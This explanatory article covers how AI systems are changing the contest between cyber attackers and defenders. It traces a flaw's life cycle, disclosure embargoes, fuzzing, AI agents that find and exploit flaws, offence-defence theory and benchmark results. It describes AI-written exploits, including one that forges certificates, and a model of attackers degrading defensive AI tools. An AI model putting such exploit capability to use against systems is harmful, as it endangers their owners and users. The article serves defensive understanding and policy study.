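# AI and the race between attackers and defenders in cyberspace

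## How software flaws are found, exploited and repaired

Attackers often break into computers through mistakes in software, and defenders spend much of their effort trying to find and repair those mistakes first. Over the past year, AI systems have become able to do much of this work with little human help. They can search code for mistakes, write programs that exploit them and draft repairs. Both attackers and defenders can use these systems.

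Most mistakes in a program are harmless or merely annoying. A few let somebody make the software do what its owner did not intend, such as release stored data or run a stranger's commands. Security specialists call such a mistake a vulnerability, or more plainly a flaw. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, the handbook of an American centre that helps researchers and companies coordinate repairs, defines the term more broadly as any condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate a security policy, whether or not that policy is written down.

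An *exploit* is working code, or a procedure, that uses a flaw to gain access, steal data or do damage. To create one, someone has to work out how to reach the flaw from outside and how to turn the misbehaviour into something useful, and for many flaws nobody ever manages this. Attackers can also get in without exploiting a software flaw, for example by using stolen passwords or tricking employees.

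### The life of one flaw

The following case is invented, dates included, but every step in it is ordinary.

On 14 March 2011 a volunteer adds a feature to a free library for opening image files. A library is ready-made code that other programs build in. The new code reads the picture's size from the file and uses it without checking it. A file that gives a false size can make the program write data into memory that belongs to something else. Nobody notices the flaw, because normal pictures open correctly. Over the next decade phone makers, a manufacturer of hospital scanners and a few hundred other companies copy the library, including the flaw, into their products.

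In January 2022 a contractor for an intelligence service spots the mistake and writes an exploit, a picture that gives the service control of a phone that displays it. The service adds the exploit to its *stockpile*, the flaws and exploits it keeps secret for later use. The flaw is a *zero-day*, meaning that the software's maintainers do not yet know of it or have not yet fixed it. By that definition it has been one since 2011, but now somebody can use it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study by the American research institute RAND, says the name refers to the number of days the vendor has known about the problem. Usage varies, and CERT/CC avoids the term in its guide.

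On 6 March 2023 a researcher at a security company, who knows nothing of the intelligence service, finds the same flaw and writes privately to the library's maintainers. Telling others about a flaw is called *disclosure*, and the maintainers are usually told before the public. In between is the *embargo*, an agreed period in which everyone keeps the flaw secret while the maintainers prepare a fix. The researcher allows 90 days, until 4 June, and will then publish whether or not a fix exists, because without a deadline the maintainers might not act on the report for years.

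The maintainers confirm the problem and write a *patch*, new code that removes the flaw. Here the patch is three lines that check whether the number is plausible. They work in a private copy of the code so that outsiders cannot watch, and they warn a few large distributors in confidence. The *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) wrote for small teams like this one, includes private patch development and a list of parties to tell under embargo among its preparations.

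They release the patch on 15 May 2023. The flaw is now an *n-day*, meaning that it is public and has a fix but can still be exploited on any machine that has not installed the fix. The release also helps attackers, since anyone can compare the old code with the new and see which lines changed. By 22 May a criminal gang has done this and is sending doctored pictures to companies. The researcher holds back the full technical description until 14 June to give users more time to install the patch, but the gang has already worked out the flaw from the code changes.

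Most phones install the update automatically within days. The hospital has to wait for the scanner's manufacturer to add the patch to its own software and test it, and then for a night when the scanner can be out of service, which comes on 30 September. The *patch gap*, the time between a fix's release and its installation on a given machine, is four days for one phone and four and a half months for the scanner. Some owners wrongly believe they have fixed the flaw, because another program on the same computer contains a second copy of the library. The last machine, a label printer in a warehouse, gets the fix when a technician visits for another reason on 9 October 2024, thirteen and a half years after the mistake was made.

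Real flaws can last that long or longer. In April 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, described a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another case, in the video software FFmpeg, began as a harmless mistake in 2003 and became a flaw only in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code around it.

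The intelligence service's exploit stopped working on most phones within a week of the patch. Lidestri and Rowe, in a paper on the life cycle of vulnerabilities, call exploits perishable for this reason. Once an attack comes to light, a patch normally follows and the exploit loses its value. An exploit can also lose its value before it is ever used, if someone else finds the flaw first.

### The people involved

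Most attackers are states or criminals. Intelligence services and armed forces want access for spying or sabotage, and have the resources to look for zero-days and keep them secret. Criminals mostly want money, and a gang that starts after a patch is released can still earn plenty from victims who are slow to install it. Both groups have taken up AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 governments and international bodies, notes that AI developers increasingly report attackers using their models, including some attackers with links to states.

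The defending side is more scattered. CERT/CC's guide divides it into a finder who identifies the flaw, a reporter who notifies the vendor, the vendor who makes or maintains the software, a coordinator who helps when many parties are involved, and a deployer who runs the software and has to install the fix. The finder and reporter are often the same person, but the vendor and deployer are usually separate. A deployer such as a hospital has no part in the earlier steps and does not choose when the flaw comes to light or how long the patch takes, but it alone is responsible for installing the patch. However, a cloud company that runs its own software on its own machines can be both vendor and deployer, which lets it install a fix without anyone else's cooperation.

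An attacker's position can be similarly simple. The same small group may find a flaw, write the exploit and use it, without having to keep customers online or ask anyone for permission. It may not even have to write the exploit. CERT/CC's *Terms and Definitions* also lists the role of exploit publisher, which may be a firm that sells security testing tools. Attackers can read what such a firm publishes for testers.

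Different people find flaws, fix them and install the fixes, so a tool that speeds up one of these jobs can create a backlog at the next. Valsorda (2026), a former head of security for the programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that the bottleneck has already moved from finding possible flaws to judging which are real. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a widely read weblog, reports that the yearly release of the database PostgreSQL came two months late, mainly because its team had so many AI-reported flaws to deal with. Installing fixes may be the hardest job to speed up. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) lists it among the defensive tasks that are difficult to shorten, because it takes coordination across teams and a careless update can break the system it is supposed to protect.

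The embargo coordinates this chain of people, but it works only if nobody else finds the flaw before it ends. That is no longer a safe assumption, and in November 2026 two prominent finders of flaws shortened their embargoes within days of each other. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, had given vendors 90 days to release a patch and users another 30 to install it. Under the new rules, set out in Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026), the team publishes 90 days after its report, whether or not a patch exists. This period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. The limit remains seven days for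 flaws that attackers are already using.

The two policies differ on what happens after a patch is released. Anthropic still waits 30 days before sharing full technical details. Project Zero has dropped its waiting period, arguing that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the delay gives users "a false sense of secrecy". Vendors warned Project Zero that an abrupt cut would put unfixed flaws in attackers' hands, and that some companies might decide they could never meet the deadline and stop trying. Project Zero adopted a gradual schedule in response. Anthropic makes exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure.

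### Searching for flaws before AI

The oldest method is to read the code. An expert traces data from outside the program through the code and asks at each step what the programmer assumed. In the invented library, that assumption would concern the size of the picture. Good readers can find very subtle flaws this way, but they are few, and there is far more code than they can ever read.

The other classic method, *fuzzing*, feeds a program random input until it crashes, and requires almost no understanding of the program. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) recounts that the modern version began when noise on telephone lines kept crashing programs during remote logins. The word "fuzz" originally meant the random characters. Barton Miller assigned the idea as a project in a graduate course at the University of Wisconsin in the autumn of 1988. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989),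 in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of Operating System Utilities*, then tried it on almost 90 of the small standard programs that come with UNIX, across six versions of the operating system. Between 24 and 33 per cent of the programs crashed or hung. A crash is not in itself a security flaw, but it often shows that the program has mishandled its memory in a way that an attacker can sometimes control.

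If a flaw appears only when four particular bytes in a file hold one exact value, a fuzzer that picks those bytes at random will trigger it about once in 4.3 billion tries. Later fuzzers therefore monitor the program as it runs, keep any input that reaches new code, and make small changes to that input to produce the next ones. This helps a great deal when the path to a flaw has many small steps, but much less when the flaw depends on a single unlikely condition. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the remaining weakness as "adaptivity without semantic grounding". The fuzzer adapts to which inputs reach new code, but doesn't take into account what the code is for.

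Fuzzing and human review can miss flaws that only unusual inputs trigger. A flaw that arose in FFmpeg in 2010 appears only if a single frame of video has more than 65,000 slices, while a frame of real video has a handful. Researchers have fuzzed FFmpeg about as thoroughly as any program in the world, but Carlini and colleagues point out that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed the flaw.

### How an AI agent searches

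An AI agent, in this setting, is a language model that can use tools to open files and run programs, look at the results and decide what to do next. Earlier machine-learning detectors labelled a fixed fragment of code "vulnerable" or "safe". *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) explains that an agent instead investigates the whole project and tests whether the flaws it suspects are real.

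Carlini and colleagues ran the model as an agent on a sealed-off computer that held the program and its source code, and told it little more than to find a flaw. The model reads the code, guesses what might be wrong, and runs the program to test the guess. If the guess is wrong, the model revises it and tries again. It finishes by reporting either that it found nothing or that it found a flaw, with a demonstration.

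Given the image library, an agent might notice that the code doesn't check the picture's size, guess that a huge value would overrun the memory, and test this by making a file with such a value and opening it. If the program rejects the file because of a check elsewhere in the code, the agent can read that check and look for a case it doesn't cover. A fuzzer would discard the rejected file without analysing why the program rejected it.

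Many agents can do this at once. Carlini and colleagues had the model rate every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain something interesting, then gave each agent a different file so that they would not all report the same flaw. A final agent discarded reports that were technically correct but trivial. Most of the flaws in their account were memory errors, and standard tools can confirm that these are real by detecting the illegal access when it happens. The tools do not detect other kinds of flaws, such as a website that shows one customer another's records, so somebody still has to judge what the program should have done.

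A defender can extend the search for flaws to include repairing them. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes an agent that monitors each change to a codebase, looks for flaws by reading and testing the code much as a human researcher would, and proposes a patch for a person to review. An attacker can instead take the search's demonstration of a flaw and develop it into an exploit.

### The same tools on both sides

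It is difficult to keep such agents away from attackers because some of the strongest are *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run without the maker's supervision. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai delayed the public release of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of extra safety work because it thought the model was so capable at finding and exploiting flaws. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had judged an earlier version of the model to be four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks.

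When people first ran fuzzers on a large scale, some feared, as they now do with AI, that attackers would find flaws faster, and Carlini and colleagues say that attackers did. Defenders now routinely use fuzzing to protect important free software. The team expects AI to eventually help defenders too, by letting them fix mistakes before new code ships, though attackers may have the advantage for a while. Carlini and colleagues work for the company that makes the model, but the National Academies' experts, who do not sell AI models, also expect attackers to gain in the near term. These experts are more cautious about the long term, saying that AI could shift the balance towards defenders if investment and coordination keep up.

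The experts base their near-term view on a difference between attack and defense. An attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to guard them all. But when a maintainer fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the patch is protected from it. AI strengthens both effects, and attackers and defenders can now run the same search on the same code. Bengio and colleagues leave open which side benefits more, since part of the answer depends on decisions about who gets access to the models. The answer may also change over time.

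## What it means to say that attack or defence has the advantage

Scholars of war have argued for decades about whether attack or defence has the advantage, and writers on cybersecurity borrowed the question from them. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave it its usual form in 1978. As Garfinkel and Dafoe recount in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Jervis combined the question of how much a dollar spent on attack achieves against a dollar spent on defence with the question of how much a side gains by striking first.

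Striking first can be an advantage even when attack is expensive. Suppose a state has spent years and a fortune getting into a rival's power grid, and expects the rival to discover the intrusion next month. It would do better to strike now than to wait. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann later proposed treating the gain from striking first as a separate concept, and most writers now use *offence-defence balance* to mean only how much attackers must invest, relative to defenders, to reach a given level of success.

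### From a fixed ratio to a function

Sean Lynn-Jones defined the balance in 1995 as the ratio of the attacker's spending to the defender's that an attacking state needs for victory. If it must spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1. This ratio is the same at every scale, so $6 million is just enough to beat $2 million. Glaser and Kaufmann instead compared the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Their ratio can therefore change with the size of the defender's army, although they did not discuss this at length.

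Both definitions also treat the outcome as certain, so that enough money wins and anything less loses. That is a poor fit for a cyberattack on a country's infrastructure, which may half succeed or succeed by luck. Garfinkel and Dafoe repair both problems by replacing the ratio with a function. Let A be the attacker's investment, D the defender's, and S some measure of success, such as the territory taken or the number of machines disabled. Then the success that the attacker can expect is

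E[S] = F(A, D)

To get back to a ratio, choose a level of success s and look for the cheapest way to reach it. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the result the *ratio-for-success*:

R(D) = D ÷ (the smallest A for which F(A, D) = s)

A higher R means an easier attack, so Lynn-Jones's 3:1 ratio becomes an R of one third. One can also fix the ratio of spending, for example by giving both sides equal budgets, and ask how well the attacker does.

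Their model of a ground invasion shows why R need not stay the same. In their worked case a front has ten points where an attack might come, and no more than one unit of force fits at any point. Each unit of defenders at a point destroys two units of attackers. The defender does not know where the attack will fall and spreads out evenly, while the attacker crowds into as few points as possible. Their formula then gives these values:

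| Defender's force | Force that breaks through if the attacker's is equal | Force the attacker needs to get one unit through | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0 | no force is enough | 0 |

The weapons and the terrain are the same in every row. When both armies are small, the defender's forces are spread thinly, and a larger attacking force can break through at more points. Once the defender has half a unit at every point, an attacker can no longer bring enough force to break through at any of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe find a similar rise and fall in a model of two sides searching software for flaws. They also suggest that France might have done better in 1940 if both sides had had twice the resources, because cost was one reason the Maginot Line, its chain of border fortifications, did not cover the Belgian frontier.

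This matters for AI because investment can be measured in capability as well as in dollars. A tool that doubles what each side gets for its money has the same effect as doubling both budgets, so it can shift the advantage to one side even though it helps both equally.

However, spending more on defence does not always favour the defender. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models a contest in which the attacker can also degrade the defender's own AI tools. The model uses a ratio to compare what one more unit of investment achieves for each side. The attacker's extra return from sabotaging defensive AI is zero when the defender has deployed none and grows with every unit deployed, so a defender who starts ahead can lose the lead by investing more. The invasion model has no such effect, because fortifying one point never weakens another. Which model fits a given defence depends largely on how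 easily an attacker can fool or disable its tools.

### Cost, damage, frequency and incentive

In everyday use, "advantage" covers more than the cost of success. Lohn's (2025) literature review, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, finds the term applied to expense, the extent of damage, the likelihood of conflict and the power to threaten, among other things. Four uses are worth distinguishing: what an attack costs relative to defence, how much damage attacks do, how often they happen, and how much an attacker stands to gain by striking.

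The four measures give conflicting results for ransomware, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment. *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* (Healey and Jain, 2025) collected figures from security companies and other sources. Reports from early 2024 described gangs struggling to recruit skilled people, which suggests that attacks were becoming more expensive to mount. Ransom income fell by 35 per cent that year, partly because more victims refused to pay, so attackers had less to gain. But the number of victims was at or near a record, and the losses from each attack were growing. Defenders were therefore gaining ground on cost and incentive but losing it on frequency and damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that harms become less likely and less severe when the balance shifts towards defence, but neither happened here, even though two of the usual signs of such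 a shift appeared.

A low number of attacks can also be misleading. Lohn points out that voting over the internet would be convenient but hard to protect. If a government decides not to offer it for that reason, nobody attacks it, but voters still lose the convenience because of insecurity.

A defender who could remove the incentive to attack does not always have reason to do so. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), the defender invests first, the attacker responds, and the defender tries to minimise the sum of its security spending and its expected losses. If a company would have to spend $2 million to make attacks on it pointless, and expects to lose $500,000 without that spending, it is better off remaining a target. Attacks on such a company therefore don't show that full protection is impossible.

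### The dispute before AI

In land warfare, a common rule of thumb is that an invader needs three times the defender's force. Many writers believe that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, usually for the reason the National Academies give, that an attacker needs only one way in.

Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, disputes this. Slayton, who studies science and technology at Cornell University, argues that a useful measure should compare the benefit of attack minus its cost with the benefit of defence minus its cost. The costs depend mainly on how well each organisation manages complicated technology and on how complicated its goals are. Attackers can therefore look stronger than they are when their target is a badly run company. Since skill and goals differ from case to case, Slayton concludes that a balance exists only between particular opponents,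 not across cyberspace as a whole.

Slayton's test case is Stuxnet, an American and Israeli worm, or self-spreading program, that attacked Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities in 2010 using four zero-days in Windows. *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (Slayton, 2017) estimates that it cost the attackers hundreds of millions of dollars and the defence only tens of millions. According to *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Slayton's policy brief for International Security, the largest expense was intelligence. Sabotaging the centrifuges took detailed knowledge of how Iran controlled the pressure inside them, and engineers seldom keep such knowledge on a computer that can be hacked. The operation set Iran's programme back by less than three months.

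On cost alone, defence had the advantage by roughly ten to one. But both sides seem to have valued the programme at around $10 billion a year, so a few hundred million dollars was unlikely to deter anyone. Under Slayton's definition, the value each side placed on the programme matters more here than the ratio of costs.

Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objected that Stuxnet is probably an outlier, since the target was isolated from outside networks and protecting it was fairly cheap. Healey (2021), in *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace*, compared generalising from it to studying the world's car industry through Rolls-Royce. Slayton replied that influential cases deserve study even if they are not typical, and that the estimates were meant partly to show how uncertain such figures are. Successful intruders rarely reveal their false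 starts, which are part of the cost. The organiser of an American military exercise told Slayton that nobody counted the attempts even there. Stuxnet refutes the claim that attack is always cheap in cyberspace, but it is weak evidence about attacks by a gang that will take any victim it can find.

In a 2015 article on deception, Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay made a different case against the attacker's supposed advantage. They argued that people mistake the ease of deceiving others online for the ease of attacking them. An intruder who has to stay hidden must act with restraint, because one careless step can expose the whole operation. Defenders can also deceive, for example by setting up decoys.

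This argument is strongest for spying. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) accepts that deception matters most for long intrusions into well-guarded targets, but recalls attacks that hardly needed it. In January 2003, a worm called SQL Slammer infected nearly every vulnerable machine on the internet in under ten minutes. The investment bank where Healey worked had to disconnect from the internet for a week while it installed the patch. Healey expects AI to bring back similar conditions for a while, with so many new flaws that attackers have less need to hide.

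### Measuring the whole system

Much of this disagreement comes from looking at different levels of conflict. Healey's 2021 article separates five: one system against a threat, one attacker against one defender, the daily clashes between rival cyber forces, campaigns between states, and everybody on the internet at once. Slayton's argument concerns the second level. Healey cares most about the last, where a single flaw in widely used software can expose millions of machines. Even counting attacks is difficult at this level. In 2020 it emerged that Russian spies had slipped malicious code into an update from the software company SolarWinds. Healey asks whether to count that as one campaign, as the 110 organisations the spies entered, or as the 18,000 they could have entered.

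Healey proposes following trends instead of looking for an exact number. Healey and Jain sort existing data under three headings and ask what each would look like if defenders were winning. Under *threat*, attackers would have to use harder methods and defenders would catch them sooner. Under *vulnerability*, software would contain fewer serious flaws and owners would patch faster. Under *consequence*, incidents would be fewer and less costly. In *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, Schneier (2025) welcomed this as the first framework that covers everyone together and not just individual networks.

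Up to early 2025, measures of threat and vulnerability were mostly improving for defenders. The security company Mandiant reported that the time to detect and remove an intruder had fallen from more than 400 days in 2011 to about a dozen. Veracode, which scans software for mistakes, found that the share of applications free of the best-known kinds of serious web flaw rose from 32 to 52 per cent in five years. But the consequences of attacks got worse. Cyentia, a research firm, found that companies were reporting 6.5 times as many incidents per quarter as in 2008, with a median loss about 15 times as high.

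Some of these signs can be read either way. In 2021 Healey suggested that attackers might be gaining if people found more zero-days in use and those zero-days lasted longer. In 2025 Healey and Jain treated a rise in the number and price of zero-days as good news for defenders, because it may mean that quick patching has left attackers with fewer older flaws to use. Both readings are reasonable, so a rising count doesn't show which side is gaining.

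A larger problem is that the trends track results (S, in Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms) and leave out most of what attackers and defenders spend (A and D), which also affects the balance. Losses could rise because attack has become easier, because more criminals have taken it up, or because companies now keep more of their business online. Trends across the whole system are still the best guide to whether people are safer, but they are weaker evidence about whether a dollar spent on defence buys less protection than it used to.

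### Eighteen arguments about AI

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected the arguments that scholars had made for each side, nine for attack and nine for defence, and asked how AI might change them. Arguments in the same row below do not correspond to each other.

| Why defence might have the advantage | Why attack might have the advantage |
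|---|---|
| Defenders design the systems that attackers must cross | One successful attack can be enough |
| They can prepare to limit damage and recover | Attackers choose their victims |
| They can watch their own networks | Attackers choose the moment |
| They can add as much computing power as they can afford | Attackers choose what to aim for |
| Attackers must get through every layer of protection | Most targets are easy to find |
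| Defenders outnumber attackers and share what they learn | Defenders must keep their systems running |
| Attacks take time to prepare | Defenders face more bureaucracy |
| Attacks risk retaliation | Developers repeat the same mistakes in many places |
| Most attacks are illegal or widely condemned | Many systems depend on a few shared parts |

Lohn finds that AI often both strengthens and weakens the same argument about which side has the advantage. If a few AI systems write most of the world's code, they may repeat the same mistake everywhere. But a developer can tell an AI system to vary its work, which is hard to arrange among thousands of human programmers. Similarly, even if AI speeds up defence more than attack, a state may find cyberattack more useful than before, because an operation that takes days to prepare instead of months could be ready in time to support an invasion.

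Lohn concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI will favour attack or defence, because there are too many ways to count benefits and AI affects too many parts of the contest in opposing ways. The review, published in April 2025, started from AI that still made frequent errors. Lohn's next level, AI that works reliably and independently, now exists at least for finding flaws. That makes some of the predictions more urgent, but the different measures still conflict.

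### Questions narrow enough to answer

Lohn's conclusion rules out a single verdict for all of cyberspace but leaves room for narrower ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe define a balance only for a given objective, form of conflict and set of actors. Once these are specified, one might ask whether a criminal gang has to spend more or less than last year to lock a hospital's patient records, if the hospital's security spending stays the same. That question has an answer, even if nobody has yet collected the data. It also concerns a change in the balance, and Lohn considers it more useful to know which way AI shifts the balance than which side is ahead.

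CSET's summary of the review says that if AI does routine security work reliably and defenders keep up with the faster discovery of flaws, they could gain more than attackers, because they can also slow attackers down. It calls that outcome "far from guaranteed". *Tipping the Scales* (2025) adds that the advantage will vary from tool to tool, and that decisions about AI research and deployment can shape it.

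Combining the narrow answers into an overall one requires deciding how much weight to give each organisation. Healey and Jain cite figures showing that, since 2008, the largest companies have become a third less likely to suffer an incident, while small businesses have become twice as likely to. Defenders could therefore appear to be winning over that period if businesses are weighted by revenue, but losing if every business counts equally.

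AI may make one of the missing numbers, the attacker's cost, easier to obtain. Slayton could estimate the cost of Stuxnet only afterwards and to the nearest power of ten, whereas a tester can count every attempt an AI agent makes and add up the cost. Healey's 2026 article cites a test in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview produced eight exploits from known flaws in a few hours for well under $20,000. That figure covers one step of an attack. The defender's costs are harder to add up, since for a hospital they include testing the patch and taking a scanner out of service for the night.

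## What AI systems can now find and exploit

AI systems have become much better at finding flaws and writing exploits, but progress in finding flaws is harder to measure. In a test, the organisers can plant flaws and count how many a system finds. But nobody knows how many flaws real software contains, so researchers can count the flaws a system finds there but can't tell what share it missed.

### A contest with planted flaws

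DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven of the 42 teams from the earlier rounds competed, using systems built to find and repair flaws without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final. The systems ran for about 143 hours on 53 challenges made from real open-source programs, such as the network analyser Wireshark. Each team had $85,000 to spend on computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most of them handmade imitations of old ones, so that a model could not recall the answer from its training data. To prove it had found a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program crash or misbehave.

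Together, the systems in the final searched 54 million lines of code, found 54 of the planted flaws (86 per cent) and fixed 43 (68 per cent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semi-final a year earlier, systems found 37 per cent and fixed 25 per cent. Systems in the final took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each completed task cost about $152. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gave lower figures of 77 and 61 per cent because of a miscount of the planted flaws, which the agency later corrected.

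Language models account for only part of these results. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the parts of the programs that held the flaws, for up to six hours at a time, and it found 34 of the 63. The contestants found another 22 that this fuzzer missed. Of these, 14 were in Java programs, where the fuzzer had found only 4 of 23 flaws. The researchers attribute this improvement largely to language models.

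Reliability also affected the ranking. Two strong systems stopped working partway through the final, and another crashed after producing more than 1,200 inputs for the same flaw. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied only basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

The contest was easier than real work in one respect, because the organisers supplied the small programs that feed input to the code under test. But the systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The maintainers of the affected software independently found and fixed one of these flaws during the contest.

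### Searching real software

In 2024, Google's agent Big Sleep found a real flaw in SQLite, a database built into most phones and web browsers. The developers fixed it before the code reached an official release. Google now uses Big Sleep alongside CodeMender, a tool that repairs flaws automatically.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a much larger search. It began on 7 April 2026, when the company gave Apple, Microsoft, Google and other partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. Anthropic (2026) said at the launch that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The partners search their own software, and Anthropic searches open-source projects.

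After a month, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, the two most serious grades. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Cloudflare judged that Anthropic's model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its browser Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Anthropic model.

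By October, Anthropic estimated that its partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The company surveyed only some partners and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Outsiders cannot check these figures. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German AI publication KIberblick, points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own software quietly, so only the open-source part of the project is visible.

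For that part, Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard. The model first produces candidates, which can be anything from a crash to an untested suspicion. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the problem, decides whether it is real and how serious it is, and writes a report for the maintainers. Some reports skip this check, often because the maintainers have asked to see unreviewed findings. The dashboard gave these totals on 2 November 2026:

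| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without review | 3,225 |
| Known to be fixed | 629 |

The firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates, and they confirmed 94.2 per cent of those. Anthropic gives priority to the flaws that look most serious, so the reviewed candidates are not a random sample, and the rest may be confirmed at a higher or lower rate. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also explains that the confirmed findings include flaws somebody had already reported and flaws the maintainers do not intend to fix. In November the company lowered some of its totals after discovering that many of the findings it had reported duplicated its other findings.

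Despite these reservations, outside experts have confirmed thousands of flaws in widely used code. One was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit for this flaw that could forge the certificates browsers use to recognise a website, so an attacker could have run a convincing copy of a bank's site. The developers have since fixed the flaw.

### How much of the advance was new

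When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it described a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws. Some people thought this was exaggerated, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several tests and its release had caused no catastrophe. The research organisation Epoch AI and the security researcher Timothée Chauvin collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026).

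Researchers found strong evidence of a leap in AI systems' ability to exploit flaws. They combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits, into a single index. One of the tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets a description of a flaw and scores points for each of 16 steps towards full control. Another test, ExploitGym, uses 898 flaws in a wider range of software but switches off the standard protections.

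On the combined index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The sceptics had often relied on results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or on tests so easy for both models that the results could not show a difference. The index also includes some tests on simulated networks, where the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* likewise found a significant improvement.

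The claim about finding flaws was harder to settle, because the available tests had become too easy for the best models. Epoch AI looked instead at the flaws that 21 large organisations had published. The number rated high or critical was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use of its models through Glasswing, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme added to that investment. The increase could therefore mean that people were searching harder, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid for the search. Mozilla's tenfold increase doesn't rule this out unless Mozilla put the same effort into both versions.

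Epoch AI's main counterexample is curl, a data transfer tool that experts and several AI programs had already examined thoroughly. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in it, but after hours of checking, the maintainers confirmed only one, of low severity. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools had. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that AI was already very good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview. That is plausible, but one project is weak evidence, and even a very thorough search would have found little in curl if few flaws remained.

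Anthropic's claim about exploits therefore held up in the review, as did the claim that the model is very good at finding flaws, perhaps as good as an elite researcher. The claim that it finds many more flaws than its predecessors for the same money remains unproven. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantage in finding flaws is that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better, which saves the people who check its reports a great deal of time.

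### Why the work suits AI training

AI companies can train models to do this work because a computer can often check the result. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, a checker scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the model to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. This is slow and expensive if an expert has to score every attempt, but a computer can usually check quickly and at almost no cost whether an input crashes a program.

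CyberGym, one of the tests in Epoch AI's index, contains 1,507 exercises based on old flaws. The model gets a description of a flaw and has to write code that triggers it. To test whether the model triggered the right flaw, the checker runs this code on the old version of the program and on the patched one, and counts a success only if the old version crashes and the patched one does not. If any crash counts, the best models succeed more than 95 per cent of the time.

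A successful exploit has to do more than crash the program, but a computer can check this too. ExploitGym includes a secret piece of text that a model can obtain only by running its own code on the target. Returning the text shows that the model broke in, though the test still uses a second AI model to judge whether it used the intended flaw.

These checks remain useful after training, when an agent uses them to test its own guesses. Epoch AI thinks this is part of the reason Mythos Preview raises so few false alarms. In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a follow-up to the review, Chauvin expects maintainers to benefit too, since a working demonstration shows them what a flaw can do without a long written argument. But the same skill gives attackers ready-to-use exploits, and Chauvin expects AI that writes exploits to favour attackers in most other respects.

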